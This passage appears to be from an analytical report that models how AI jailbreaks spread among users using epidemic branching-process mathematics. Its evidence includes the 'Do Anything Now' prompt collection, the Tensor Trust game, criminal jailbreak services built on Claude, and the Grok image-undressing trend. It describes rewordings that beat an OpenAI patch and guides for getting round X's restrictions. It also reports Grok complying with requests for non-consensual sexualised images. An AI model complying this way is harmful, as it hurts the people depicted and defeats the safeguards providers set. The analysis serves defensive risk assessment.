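A small chance of take-off therefore limits how often jailbreaks spread widely, but not how far they spread once they take off. Suppose users of a chatbot with 100 million users create 100 separate jailbreaks, each starting with one adopter, an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1. About seven take off on average, and each of those reaches about 58 million people. With Poisson offspring, about 58 take off, and each again reaches about 58 million (own calculation). The average share of users reached per jailbreak is 4 per cent with a k of 0.1 and 34 per cent with Poisson offspring. Hardly any jailbreak would land near either average, because most of those that fail to take off stop after a handful of adopters, while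 those that take off reach more than half of all users.

Those numbers are unrealistically high for a jailbreak, because most chatbot users have no interest in one. Miller notes that differences in susceptibility mainly change the final size of an epidemic, not the chance that one occurs. If only one user in a hundred would ever adopt the technique, but each early adopter still recruits 1.5 others on average, the chance of take-off is unchanged. If the technique does take off, it reaches 58 per cent of that 1 per cent, or about 583,000 of the 100 million users (own calculation). Miller's earlier paper, *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics*, finds that the infected share is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. For a known R and even mixing, the final-size equation therefore gives a ceiling on the expected reach of a technique that takes off.

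The same distinction affects which countermeasures work best. According to *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008), measures that affect people's infectiousness unevenly are best for preventing an epidemic, and measures that affect their susceptibility unevenly are best for limiting its size. Suppose a technique has an R of 3 and Poisson offspring, so its chance of take-off and its final size are both 94 per cent. A provider could halve R by blocking the technique for half of its users. The chance of take-off, starting from someone who can use it, would fall to 58 per cent and the final size to 29 per cent. If the provider instead stopped half of all adopters from sharing, the chance of take-off would fall to 29 per cent and the final size to 58 per cent (own calculation).

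Records of the jailbreaks that spread widely are also poor evidence of the chance of take-off. Miller simulated outbreaks in ten small populations and tried to recover the offspring distribution from their final sizes. The method usually estimated R well, but even with 100 outbreaks it had trouble distinguishing distributions with a similar R. To learn how unevenly people share a jailbreak, a provider would need to know how many jailbreaks died out early, and those are the ones it is least likely to notice.

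### Starts that are already large

Early extinction is likely only when few people start sharing a technique. If it begins with a fixed fraction of users, however small, Kurtz's theorem applies from the first day, and there is no early random phase in which the technique is likely to die out. Suppose 0.1 per cent of 100 million users, or 100,000 people, start sharing a jailbreak independently. With an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, the probability that all of their chains die out has about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point (own calculation).

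In practice, a much smaller start is enough. With the same R and k, 100 independent starters reduce the chance of extinction to about 0.1 per cent. They also make the timing more predictable. In the example with exponentially distributed sharing times and a two-day doubling time, the standard deviation of the delay is 3.7 days for a surviving chain with one starter and about 16 hours with 100 starters (own calculation). Barbour and colleagues show that this variation disappears as the number of starters grows.

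If R is below 1, a technique doesn't take off even if many people start sharing it at once. Suppose a million of the 100 million users start sharing a technique with an R of 0.8, and everyone is equally susceptible. The branching formula m/(1 − R) gives an expected total of 5 million adopters. The equations give 4.5 million, because some attempts reach people who already have the technique. With an R of 1.5, the same million starters would almost certainly lead to about 59 million adopters (own calculation).

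## How do jailbreaks pass from one user to another?

Calculating the bounds requires a value for R and often a measure of how unevenly people share. Both have to come from records of real sharing. Two such records, both from 2023 and early 2024, are large enough to be useful. One is a collection of jailbreaks that people posted online, which covers real use but doesn't show who copied from whom. The other is the log of a game, which does show this, although the participants played only for virtual money. For channels that have developed since then, such as crime forums and private reports to companies, the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

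### What people posted in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites that collect prompts. The researchers counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, based mostly on tags that users had attached.

At least 803 accounts posted these jailbreaks, and 632 (79 per cent) did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days. They shared nine jailbreaks each on average, so 3.5 per cent of the accounts supplied about 18 per cent of the collection (own calculation). The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

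This looks like the uneven spreading that a small k describes, but it doesn't measure k. That would require knowing how many people each adopter recruits, and one post may recruit nobody while another recruits hundreds. The data also leave out people who used a jailbreak without ever posting one, who are probably the majority. The simple upper bound on the chance of take-off needs only the shares of adopters who recruit nobody or one person, but estimating those shares would require a sample of all users, not just posters.

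Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families. About 91 per cent had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each larger family over 208 days. Branching-process theory predicts a pattern like this, in which many chains stop early and a few grow large. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people pass on the jailbreaks that work and the others soon vanish.

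Their own tests give that explanation only partial support. They put a long list of forbidden questions to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. It answered 41 per cent of the questions with no jailbreak, 69 per cent with jailbreaks from the large families, and 64 per cent with a sample of 129 jailbreaks from the rest. Excellent jailbreaks were more common in the large families, where 27 per cent of those tested worked more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. Still, plenty of jailbreaks that worked very well never caught on. Bad luck in the first few copies could account for this, but so could anything else that success rates leave out, such as how awkward a jailbreak was to use or how many followers its author had. (The rates themselves are out of date. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language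 Models* (2026) found that three recent Claude models resist most automated jailbreaks.)

Treating each family as a branching tree would be a mistake, because similar wording doesn't establish who copied whom, and a family may have had several independent starts. Some of the small families may also have been young, since a family that began in November 2023 could not have lasted 208 days before the collection ended.

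The shortest chains seem to be missing as well. Based on the averages, the 131 families can include at most about 600 of the 803 accounts (own calculation). The other accounts presumably posted jailbreaks that weren't similar enough to anyone else's to form a family. Their chains ended with the first person, and estimating an extinction probability requires data on such chains.

Until September 2023, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. From then on, the websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection. Some users packaged a jailbreak together with a model, so visitors could use it without copying any text. After the shift to websites, one page could serve a mass audience, which the family-tree model describes poorly.

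Some users tried to keep their jailbreaks from spreading. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the messages and found members asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Diseases have no equivalent of this. Sharing a jailbreak widely makes it more likely to be patched, and the sharer may then lose the use of it, so adopters have a reason to keep R low.

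Patches partly worked. The same jailbreaks from the large families succeeded 67 per cent of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but only 10 per cent of the time on the November version. Without a jailbreak, the November version answered 42 per cent of the questions. It also refused harmless sums when they came with one of these jailbreaks, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks.

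Rewording easily got around the safeguard. The success rate of the best jailbreak from the large families had fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 48 per cent, but changing a tenth of the jailbreak's words raised the rate to 86 per cent. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a jailbreak's original score on the patched model. Three jailbreaks from the smaller families still worked more than 80 per cent of the time without rewording, perhaps because OpenAI had never come across them. A patch can therefore reduce the R of one text to almost zero while the technique behind it continues to spread in reworded versions.

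### A game that logged who received what

The best evidence of person-to-person copying comes from the game Tensor Trust. Each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and robs other accounts by sending text that gets the model to grant access. These texts are prompt injections, which make a model ignore its instructions, and many don't defeat any safety training. But people write and copy them much as they do jailbreaks. Players can read every attack on their own account, and see whether it succeeded, on the account's history page.

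*What Victims Take Away*, published in October 2026, analyses 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players and the rest were tests. The main difficulty was distinguishing copying from coincidence. Active players both receive and send more attacks, so they will often use a text they have received even if they never looked at it.

To deal with this, the researchers matched each text a player received with up to five others that had circulated among similar players in the previous 24 hours but hadn't reached that player. They then checked which texts the player used against somebody else within a week. Players used 10.0 per cent of the received attacks that had broken their own defence, but only 0.03 per cent of the matched texts. The gap was still between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points after adjusting for how popular each text was and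 for which text it was. Copying was also quick, with 81 per cent of the reuse in the first two weeks happening on the first day.

Players more likely learned the attacks from the history page than elsewhere, such as in a chat group they shared with the attacker. If they had learned them elsewhere, they should also have learned the attacker's other texts, but they used those no more often than the matched texts.

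Whether an attack succeeded affected its reuse more than whether it appeared to succeed. Sometimes the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued, which the game counted as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose judged that 98 per cent of these replies granted access at least in part. Players still reused only 1.0 per cent of these near-misses, against 0.7 per cent of plain failures, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. However, failed attacks were so common that they led to slightly more reuse in total than successful ones did (own calculation), so a text can spread through people for whom it didn't work.

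Reuse was concentrated among players who were already attacking others. Receiving a successful attack rather than a failed one raised the chance of reuse by 0.4 percentage points for players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, and by 17.4 points for those with 50 or more attacks in that week. A successful attack did not make its victim more likely to start attacking people. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six used a received text in their first attack. If jailbreaks behave the same way, they would spread mainly among people who already try to misuse AI systems. That would limit how many people a jailbreak could reach, but it wouldn't make take-off within that group less likely.

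The history page also helped players repair their defences. After a breach, 27 per cent of owners came back within a week. Of these, 78 per cent changed their defence and 45 per cent used the attack, or a close variant, against someone else. In the 203 breaches that allowed a before-and-after comparison, the success rate of similar attacks against the repaired account then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other accounts. But each repair protected only one account, whereas a chatbot provider that patches its model protects every conversation at once. The game is therefore closer to a world in which providers never patch their models.

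### What the game implies about R

*What Victims Take Away* counts 3,896 cases in which a player received a text and later used it for the first time. In 18 per cent of them, the sender had also received the text before using it, so it was in at least its second generation. The longest chain ran through seven targets.

We can estimate R from that 18 per cent. Suppose that m players each start with a text of their own. In a simple branching process, the first generation of people who receive a text and go on to use it has mR members on average, the second has mR², and so on. The total is

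m(R + R² + R³ + …)

and the part that belongs to the second generation or later is

m(R² + R³ + R⁴ + …).

The second sum is R times the first, so the share of later-generation cases is an estimate of R, which is about 0.18 along this channel (own calculation). A direct count gives the same answer without a model. About 700 of the 3,896 adopters got their text from another adopter in this group, an average of about 0.18 offspring per adopter.

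An R this low would make wide spread very unlikely. The average chain would have 1.2 adopters, so by Markov's inequality the chance of reaching 1,000 adopters from one start would be at most 0.12 per cent (own calculation). The estimate also includes the effect of any tendency for active players to recruit one another, because it counts the offspring of people who actually received a text and used it.

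One weakness of the method is that its estimate can never exceed 1, because the later-generation cases are part of the total. A high estimate could still have served as a warning. If a text had spread widely through the game, nearly all its adoptions would have been second generation or later, and enough of them would have pushed the estimate close to 1.

The estimate depends on having a record of the large chains as well as the small ones, because chains that die out by luck look like those of a less contagious technique. With Poisson offspring, 94 per cent of chains with an R of 3 take off, and the 6 per cent that die out have exactly the same statistics as chains with an R of 0.18 (own calculation). The Tensor Trust log covers the whole game, so a text that took off would have appeared as a chain much longer than seven.

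The 0.18 is also an average over very different texts, all of which somebody had already copied once. Players submitted 271,378 distinct texts. Leaving aside very short ones, at most about 3,200 passed word for word from an attacker to a target who then used them (own calculation). R was therefore far below 0.18 for a typical new text, though it may have been well above that for the best ones. Two of the most popular texts reached 302 and 131 players, and in each case 38 of those players reused the text within a week. If every copied text had had an R of 0.18, the chance of finding a chain of seven anywhere in the log would have been about one in ten (own calculation), which weakly suggests that a few texts spread better than the rest.

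The average R can be low even when some techniques are likely to spread widely. Suppose 99 techniques out of 100 have an R of 0.15 and one has an R of 3. The average is 0.18, but with Poisson offspring the technique with an R of 3 avoids extinction from a single start 94 per cent of the time (own calculation). A low average is reassuring about a randomly chosen technique, but much less so about one that already seems to be catching on.

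Reworded copies are the largest gap in the estimate. The 3,896 cases count only texts that were identical except for capital letters and spacing, but players often altered what they copied. Attackers had received the same text beforehand in 23.2 per cent of successful attacks, and a similar text in another 14.8 per cent. In another 13.8 per cent, other players had used the text earlier, but the log doesn't show how the attacker got it. Some of these attackers may have found it on a forum or heard about it from a friend, and others may have thought of it independently. In branching-process terms, each of these attacks is either an offspring that the estimate missed or a new introduction.

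If every similar text and every text of unknown origin came from an earlier adopter, and all of them were passed on as often as the exact copies were, R would rise to between 0.4 and 0.5, still well below 1. The range depends on whether we scale by successful attacks or by all attacks (own calculation). I wouldn't put much weight on this rough estimate, because nobody has counted generations within the families of similar texts, the largest of which contained 1,667 texts. R could be higher for a technique than for a single wording of it.

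The target of every attack in the game also received a copy of it, which doesn't happen when someone jailbreaks a chatbot in private. But people who want to share a jailbreak can send it to any number of others, whereas players in the game had no reason to give a good attack away. R for jailbreaks among chatbot users could therefore be higher or lower than 0.18.

### Hobbyists, sellers and private reports

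Hobbyists still share jailbreaks openly. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) examined a popular set of Claude jailbreaks that their creator distributes through the code-hosting site GitHub, Reddit and a personal website. A Reddit forum for jailbreaking Claude, where people widely discuss this set, has about 37,000 visitors and 148 contributions a week. That is about 250 visitors per contribution (own calculation), and many contributions are probably comments or questions.

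The author also publishes new versions as models change. Ackles and Whitson note that the version for Claude Opus 5.5 uses a different approach from the one for earlier Opus models. Users who want a jailbreak that still works have good reason to return to the author instead of whoever first told them about it. The resulting tree is wide and shallow, with one parent and many offspring who may never recruit anyone.

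Criminals have begun to sell access to jailbreaks as a service. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), from the security company Cato Networks, follows a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim. In March 2026 Trim posted a free guide to getting malware out of Claude Opus, and by June was marketing a finished product that tests websites for weaknesses. The product has the jailbreaks built in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security news site, reports that Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for business partners.

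The guide and the product spread in different ways. Anyone who read the guide could copy it and pass it on, as in a branching process. Customers of the product benefit from the jailbreak without seeing the text, so they can recommend the seller but can't share the technique. The number of people who use it therefore depends on sales. The provider can also act against the product by closing the accounts it runs on, but that may not delay a seller for long, given that Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4.

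Other security companies describe a busy market. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums, GitHub, Telegram channels and marketplaces, and in direct messages. One forum post was still advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) lists offers of Claude jailbreaks on Telegram and describes a forum member who claimed to have got past Claude Fable 5's hidden instructions a day after the model's release.

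These reports are good evidence that people advertise jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that anyone adopts them. The companies that wrote the reports sell protection against such threats, and advertisers exaggerate. Sophos, which collected adverts for AI-based crime tools in 2026, did not validate the sellers' claims. Advertisers may have kept promoting the 2023 ChatGPT jailbreak long after it stopped working.

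Even a prominent jailbreak claim can be hard to judge. In June 2026 Pliny the Liberator, the best-known public jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. A count of introductions that includes such posts may therefore include techniques that never worked.

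Some people who find jailbreaks choose not to publish them. In August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on social media. OpenAI had just launched a $500,000 challenge for researchers who reported new risks, but Pliny went public instead of reporting privately (Dataconomy, 2025). In July 2026, however, Pliny decided to withhold a method. People who hear that a model can be broken, but not how, have nothing to copy. They may still look for their own methods, and each one they found and shared would be a new introduction.

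Companies encourage people to report jailbreaks privately. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform on which researchers report security flaws. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak no points for ease of access if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A confidential report keeps the jailbreak from spreading from that reporter to other users, but somebody else can still find the same technique.

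### Techniques that nobody counts

All the public records have survivorship bias. Researchers can see a technique only if somebody posts it and the post stays up, and a study of jailbreak families includes it only if other people post something similar.

Many techniques drop out at the first stage. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on the web, and that all seven were patched. The institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Its testers also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol "within hours", according to Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before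 release. A researcher collecting forum posts would not find such techniques unless somebody leaked or rediscovered them.

The share of jailbreaks that spread widely depends heavily on which ones are counted. In a made-up example, people invent 1,000 jailbreaks and post 200 of them. Nobody copies 180 of those, 18 spread a little and two spread widely. A researcher who studies only families of similar texts sees just the 20 that were copied and concludes that 10 per cent of jailbreaks spread widely. The figure is 1 per cent of all posted jailbreaks and 0.2 per cent of all invented ones.

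Once someone shares a jailbreak, the chance that it spreads widely is 1 per cent. The 800 that nobody posted don't belong in that calculation, but they probably differ from the 200 that people did post. Inventors have reason to sell a jailbreak that works well on a current model, report it for a reward or keep it among friends, while they lose nothing by giving away one that barely works. Public posts may therefore underrepresent the strongest techniques.

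Private sharing hides jailbreaks that spread as well as those that die out. If a jailbreak passes through a few hundred people in closed groups who have all agreed to keep it secret, it may never enter a public collection, or may enter only when someone breaks the agreement months later. By then it has many adopters, any of whom could start a public chain. A researcher who treats the first public post as a single introduction will therefore underestimate the chance of take-off.

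## What if one post reaches thousands and stays online?

A technique that dies out can still reach many people first, and most of them may adopt it very early. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak where a million people see it, and 2 per cent try it almost at once, giving 20,000 adopters. If each adopter passes it to 0.5 others on average, the formula m/(1 − R) gives an expected total of 40,000. The spread is certain to end, usually after about 15 generations, but 35,000 of the expected adoptions come in the first three (own calculation).

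Luck has little effect on that total. Even with a k of 0.1, the standard deviation is only about 700 people (own calculation), because luck averages out over 20,000 separate chains. The main uncertainty is how many people see the post and how many of them try the technique, and the extinction theorems cover neither. If R were above 1, a start this large would skip the early random phase, and take-off would be practically certain.

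We could instead treat the person who posts as an ordinary adopter with 20,000 offspring, so that such people count towards R even if they are extremely rare. If one adopter in 40,000 makes a post like this, R, the average number of offspring, rises from 0.5 to 1, and the expected total becomes infinite. Researchers who surveyed 4,000 adopters would have a nine in ten chance of meeting none of these people, in which case they would estimate R at 0.5 (own calculation).

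### Broadcasts and chains

Large cascades on social media often result more from broadcasts like this than from long chains. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) examined about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. A cascade is an item that one user introduces, such as a link to a video, plus all the reposts that descend from it. They described each cascade's shape by its structural virality, the average number of steps between two people in the tree of reposts, over all possible pairs. When everybody copies from one source, structural virality is about 2 however many people there are, because any two copiers are two steps apart. If 10,000 people got the item through a tree in which each person passed it to two others, it would be about 20 (own calculation).

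Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people. Among image and video cascades with at least 10,000 reposts, median structural virality was still below 3. It was between 7 and 8 for petitions, and for news it rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 to just under 8 in cascades of 3,000. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news and close to zero for everything else. Individual cascades varied widely, from pure broadcasts to trees with many generations, but Goel and colleagues conclude that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast.

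The average cascade had 1.3 members, which would imply an R of about 0.23 if everyone spread items equally well. That is close to the 0.18 for copied attacks in the game Tensor Trust. But a branching process with Poisson offspring and an R of 0.23 would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of reaching 100 people. About 99 per cent of the people in these cascades had either introduced the item or copied it directly from the introducer, so most content spread very little beyond one person's audience. R therefore fell after the first step. Introducers recruited roughly 0.29 others each, while each person they recruited led to only about 0.05 more (own calculation, from rounded figures).

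Goel and colleagues also tried to reproduce these patterns in simulated networks of 25 million users. They kept R below 1 because large cascades are rare in the data. When all users had similar numbers of contacts and some items were more infectious than others, the large cascades were always long chains, unlike those on Twitter. A network in which a few accounts had enormous followings matched Twitter more closely, but didn't reproduce the variety of cascade shapes. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating online platforms, reproduced the main results from the published description alone, so a programming error is unlikely to explain them.

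Unequal followings also change what an R below 1 guarantees. In a large random network, a contagion can sustain itself once R, worked out for a user with the average number of contacts, exceeds

1/(1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the number of contacts divided by the average. If c is 3, the threshold is 0.1 (own calculation). R for an average user can therefore be well below 1 while the technique still has a chance of taking off, because it tends to reach the people with the most contacts.

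Researchers usually have to guess who copied from whom, and *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compared ten ways of guessing. Of 135 comparisons between the resulting cascade shapes, 122 showed a significant difference. Rules that favour the most recent earlier post produce longer chains. Goel's team used such a rule, so the rule probably doesn't explain why they found so few long chains.

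Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Go viral or go broadcast?*, object that structural virality ignores where a cascade began. If a celebrity copies a stranger's post and 10,000 followers copy the celebrity, the score is nearly the same as if the celebrity had posted first. Their alternative measure accounts for the starting point, and it rises with size in 344,396 Reddit discussions. This is weak evidence for long chains because the measure adds a term for every person with at least one descendant, so larger trees tend to score higher anyway. Replying to a post also isn't the same as adopting what it describes.

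The balance between broadcasts and chains probably depends on the content. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that broadcasts are the main mechanism in very large cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo. But *A Large-Scale Study of the Twitter Follower Network* (2021), which examined tweets about prescription drug abuse, found that structural virality rose steadily with size, in cascades of up to 23,164 members. Drug abuse is a closer comparison to jailbreaking than everyday topics such as holiday photos. Goel's team suspect that petitions travel through longer chains because few large accounts promote them, and the same may be true of drug-abuse tweets. Jailbreaks could spread either by broadcast or through chains, since celebrities rarely post them but hobbyists gather around a few well-known authors.

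### The Grok image-editing trend

The best-documented case of a misuse technique spreading in public began in late December 2025, when the social network X added a feature that let users edit any posted image with one click. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, and anyone can call on it by mentioning it in a post. Users found that Grok would undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. It complied with what AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) calls "simple text prompts", so users didn't need a jailbreak and only had to learn that it would comply.

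X was almost ideal for spreading that knowledge. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that people who made such images used to need a separate tool and then a place to publish the result, whereas on X requesting an image also generated and published it. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 mentions of Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 95.3 per cent were replies to other posts, nearly all by someone other than the original poster. Each request was therefore a public demonstration of the exact wording used, often visible to somebody else's followers.

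Prominent accounts brought in much larger audiences. The trend began with some women editing pictures of themselves, according to *Put Her In A Bikini* (Kanchwala, 2026). esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all* reports that adult content creators then joined in for publicity, and that one creator's posts drew 30 million impressions on 2 January alone. If one impression in 10,000 led somebody to try the technique, that creator's posts would have produced 3,000 adopters in a day (own calculation). MustShareNews' *Viral Grok lewding trend causes outrage in Japan* describes two other posts with more than 15 million views each.

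The largest jump followed posts by Musk. On 31 December he shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times). Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting then, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts can't explain the whole increase, because the editing feature was only about two days old. One count put the peak at 199,612 requests on 2 January, but it probably covered only some kinds of request, because Grok was posting an average of about 490,000 images a day (own calculation).

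Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) uses a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images posted from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool classed 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million, with a sampling error of about 30,000 images either way (own calculation). The second estimate is higher mainly because it includes men and children and counts any photorealistic person in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing.

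Neither figure counts adopters. Bouchaud's collection of 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each. If that ratio held for all 4.4 million images, they came from fewer than two million accounts, and possibly far fewer, because a sample misses many of each user's images (own calculation). Neither group established whether the people shown had consented, so some of the images will be ones people requested of themselves.

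*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's own account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, according to the New York Times, or on 9 January, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. On 14 January it added technical limits on undressing people in images. The number of images fell sharply after the first restriction, but the restrictions on X didn't apply to Grok's app or website. The case is still in the courts. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026.

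A burst of growth doesn't prove person-to-person spread, so fitting an epidemic curve to these numbers isn't a reliable way to estimate R. In the Twitter data, the most chain-like cascade in a sample grew along almost the same curve as the most broadcast-like one. Identical wording doesn't prove that people copied each other either. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) of about 1,600 abusive requests from one hour on 7 January, found similar or repeated wording in more than half of them. But CIR had searched by keyword, which favours repetition, and thousands of people could easily have thought of such plain requests independently. A log made copying visible in Tensor Trust, but nobody outside X has a comparable log of who saw which request.

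The requests on X declined after the surge but did not stop, although Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* had predicted during the surge that they would "probably peter out". Fontana and colleagues sampled about 50,000 conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had made an image. In about 3 per cent, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced it. Such cases appeared throughout the five weeks. The January percentages are based on much broader definitions, so the fall from 41 or 65 per cent to about 3 per cent exaggerates the improvement.

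The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. A fifth of these users accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine users accounted for 20 per cent. Extinction means that nobody new takes up the technique, but existing users can keep using it, so the abuse could have continued even if recruitment had stopped after January.

### When a technique gets more than one start

Grok had fulfilled similar requests in public before December. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* reports that an investigation revealed this in May 2025, after which Grok began to decline them. The technique could reasonably have been called extinct at that point, but the new editing tool later reintroduced it to a far bigger audience.

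Each new introduction gives a jailbreak another chance to take off. In the earlier example with an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, ten independent starts raised the overall chance from 7 to 50 per cent, and fifty would raise it to 97 per cent. A technique that someone rediscovers or reposts once a week would reach fifty starts within a year (own calculation). A provider can therefore be right that one post carries a 7 per cent risk and still be nearly certain to see a take-off eventually.

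The starts may not be independent, because ten people might post the same jailbreak after reading the same news story. Even without independence, the chance that at least one of m starts takes off is at most m times the chance for a single start. This cruder ceiling is 68 per cent for ten starts, but for fifty it exceeds 100 per cent and so sets no limit. To use it to show that the overall chance across fifty starts is at most 10 per cent, a provider would have to show that each start has at most a 0.2 per cent chance of taking off (own calculation).

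All this assumes that the technique is contagious enough to take off. If R is below 1, even fifty introductions will produce only small chains. A failed start may be luck, but it is also evidence about R. Suppose a provider thinks a jailbreak is equally likely to have an R of 1.5, with a k of 0.1, or an R below 1. After ten introductions that all died out, the probability of the higher value falls from 50 to about 33 per cent, and after fifty it is about 3 per cent (own calculation). This reasoning holds only if nothing has changed between starts. For example, the Grok requests of May and December were much alike, but the later ones came with a one-click button.

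Mathematicians model continual new starts as a branching process with immigration. In *n-type Markov Branching Processes with Immigration*, Li, Wang and Zang (2015) define one in which newcomers arrive from outside, even when the population is zero, and then reproduce by the same rules as everyone else. The population can therefore start again after dying out. Li and colleagues calculate an extinction probability only for a version in which arrivals stop once the population reaches zero. For the version with continuing arrivals, they study whether the population keeps returning to zero.

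With an R below 1 and a steady flow of introductions, use of the technique settles at a permanent low level. Suppose 100 people a week discover a technique independently, R is 0.8, and adopters pass it on within a week. New adopters level off at 100/(1 − 0.8), or 500 a week, which is 26,000 a year, although every individual chain dies out. If introductions are rare, the technique disappears for periods but always returns. With one introduction every ten weeks on average, and Poisson offspring with an R of 0.5, there would be no new adopters in about 84 per cent of weeks (own calculation).

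The model requires introductions to come from outside, which can be hard to verify in practice. A newspaper may write about a technique because many people are using it, and some readers may then try it. Those readers were indirectly recruited by the earlier adopters, without whom there would have been no article. Suppose each adopter directly recruits 0.8 others on average, and every 1,000 adopters lead to one article that brings in another 300. A provider that counts those 300 as outside introductions will estimate R at 0.8 and expect use to stay low and steady. But counting the article's readers, each adopter leads to 1.1 others on average (own calculation), so use of the technique can keep growing.

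### Posts that stay online

People can keep learning a jailbreak from a post for as long as it stays online. The extinction theorems can accommodate this because they are stated in terms of generations rather than days. R then has to include everyone who will ever learn the technique from the adopter's posts, even years later.

Suppose each adopter tells an average of 0.5 others within a week. One adopter in four also leaves a public post, which stays online until the website closes after two years. One person learns the technique from each post every ten months on average, so each post brings in an average of 2.4 people. Posts therefore add 0.6 per adopter, and R is 1.1. A researcher who followed adopters for only one month would estimate R at about 0.53 and wrongly conclude that extinction was certain (own calculation).

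An R above 1 isn't necessarily alarming when the gaps between adopters are this long. In this example, adoption would take nearly four years to double, even after take-off (own calculation), and few chatbots stay on the market unchanged for that long. R measures how many people each adopter recruits but not how quickly, so a provider can't use it alone to judge whether it has days or years to respond.

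Long gaps between adoptions also make it hard to tell whether a post has stopped attracting people. A post that recruits one person every ten months on average recruits nobody in about 90 per cent of months. If a provider initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the post still attracts adopters, one month without any should lower that only to about 48 per cent. Reaching 5 per cent would take about two and a half years without a new adopter, longer than the post would be up in this example. A month without recruits is much stronger evidence that a chain of private messages is no longer active if the chain would normally bring in ten people a month. The chance of an active chain recruiting nobody in a month would then be about one in 20,000 (own calculation).

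That comparison assumes that the provider sees every new adopter. If it notices only one in ten, a technique that gains ten adopters a month will still appear to gain none in 37 per cent of months (own calculation).

Instructions for misusing Grok outlasted the first wave. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that guides to getting round X's restrictions were still circulating in public, five months after X announced the restrictions. It is unknown how many people learned anything from those guides. Some may no longer have worked, but a reader who finds one that does can start a new chain long after the last one ended.

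## What if the technique, its appeal or the model changes as it spreads?

The extinction results assume that R stays the same and that each chain continues or dies out independently of the others. But a jailbreak may become more attractive as more people use it, users may rewrite it, and the provider may patch the model. Growing popularity and better variants can raise the chance of wide spread above the calculated bound. A patch that stops many chains at once usually lowers that chance, so the calculation overstates it.

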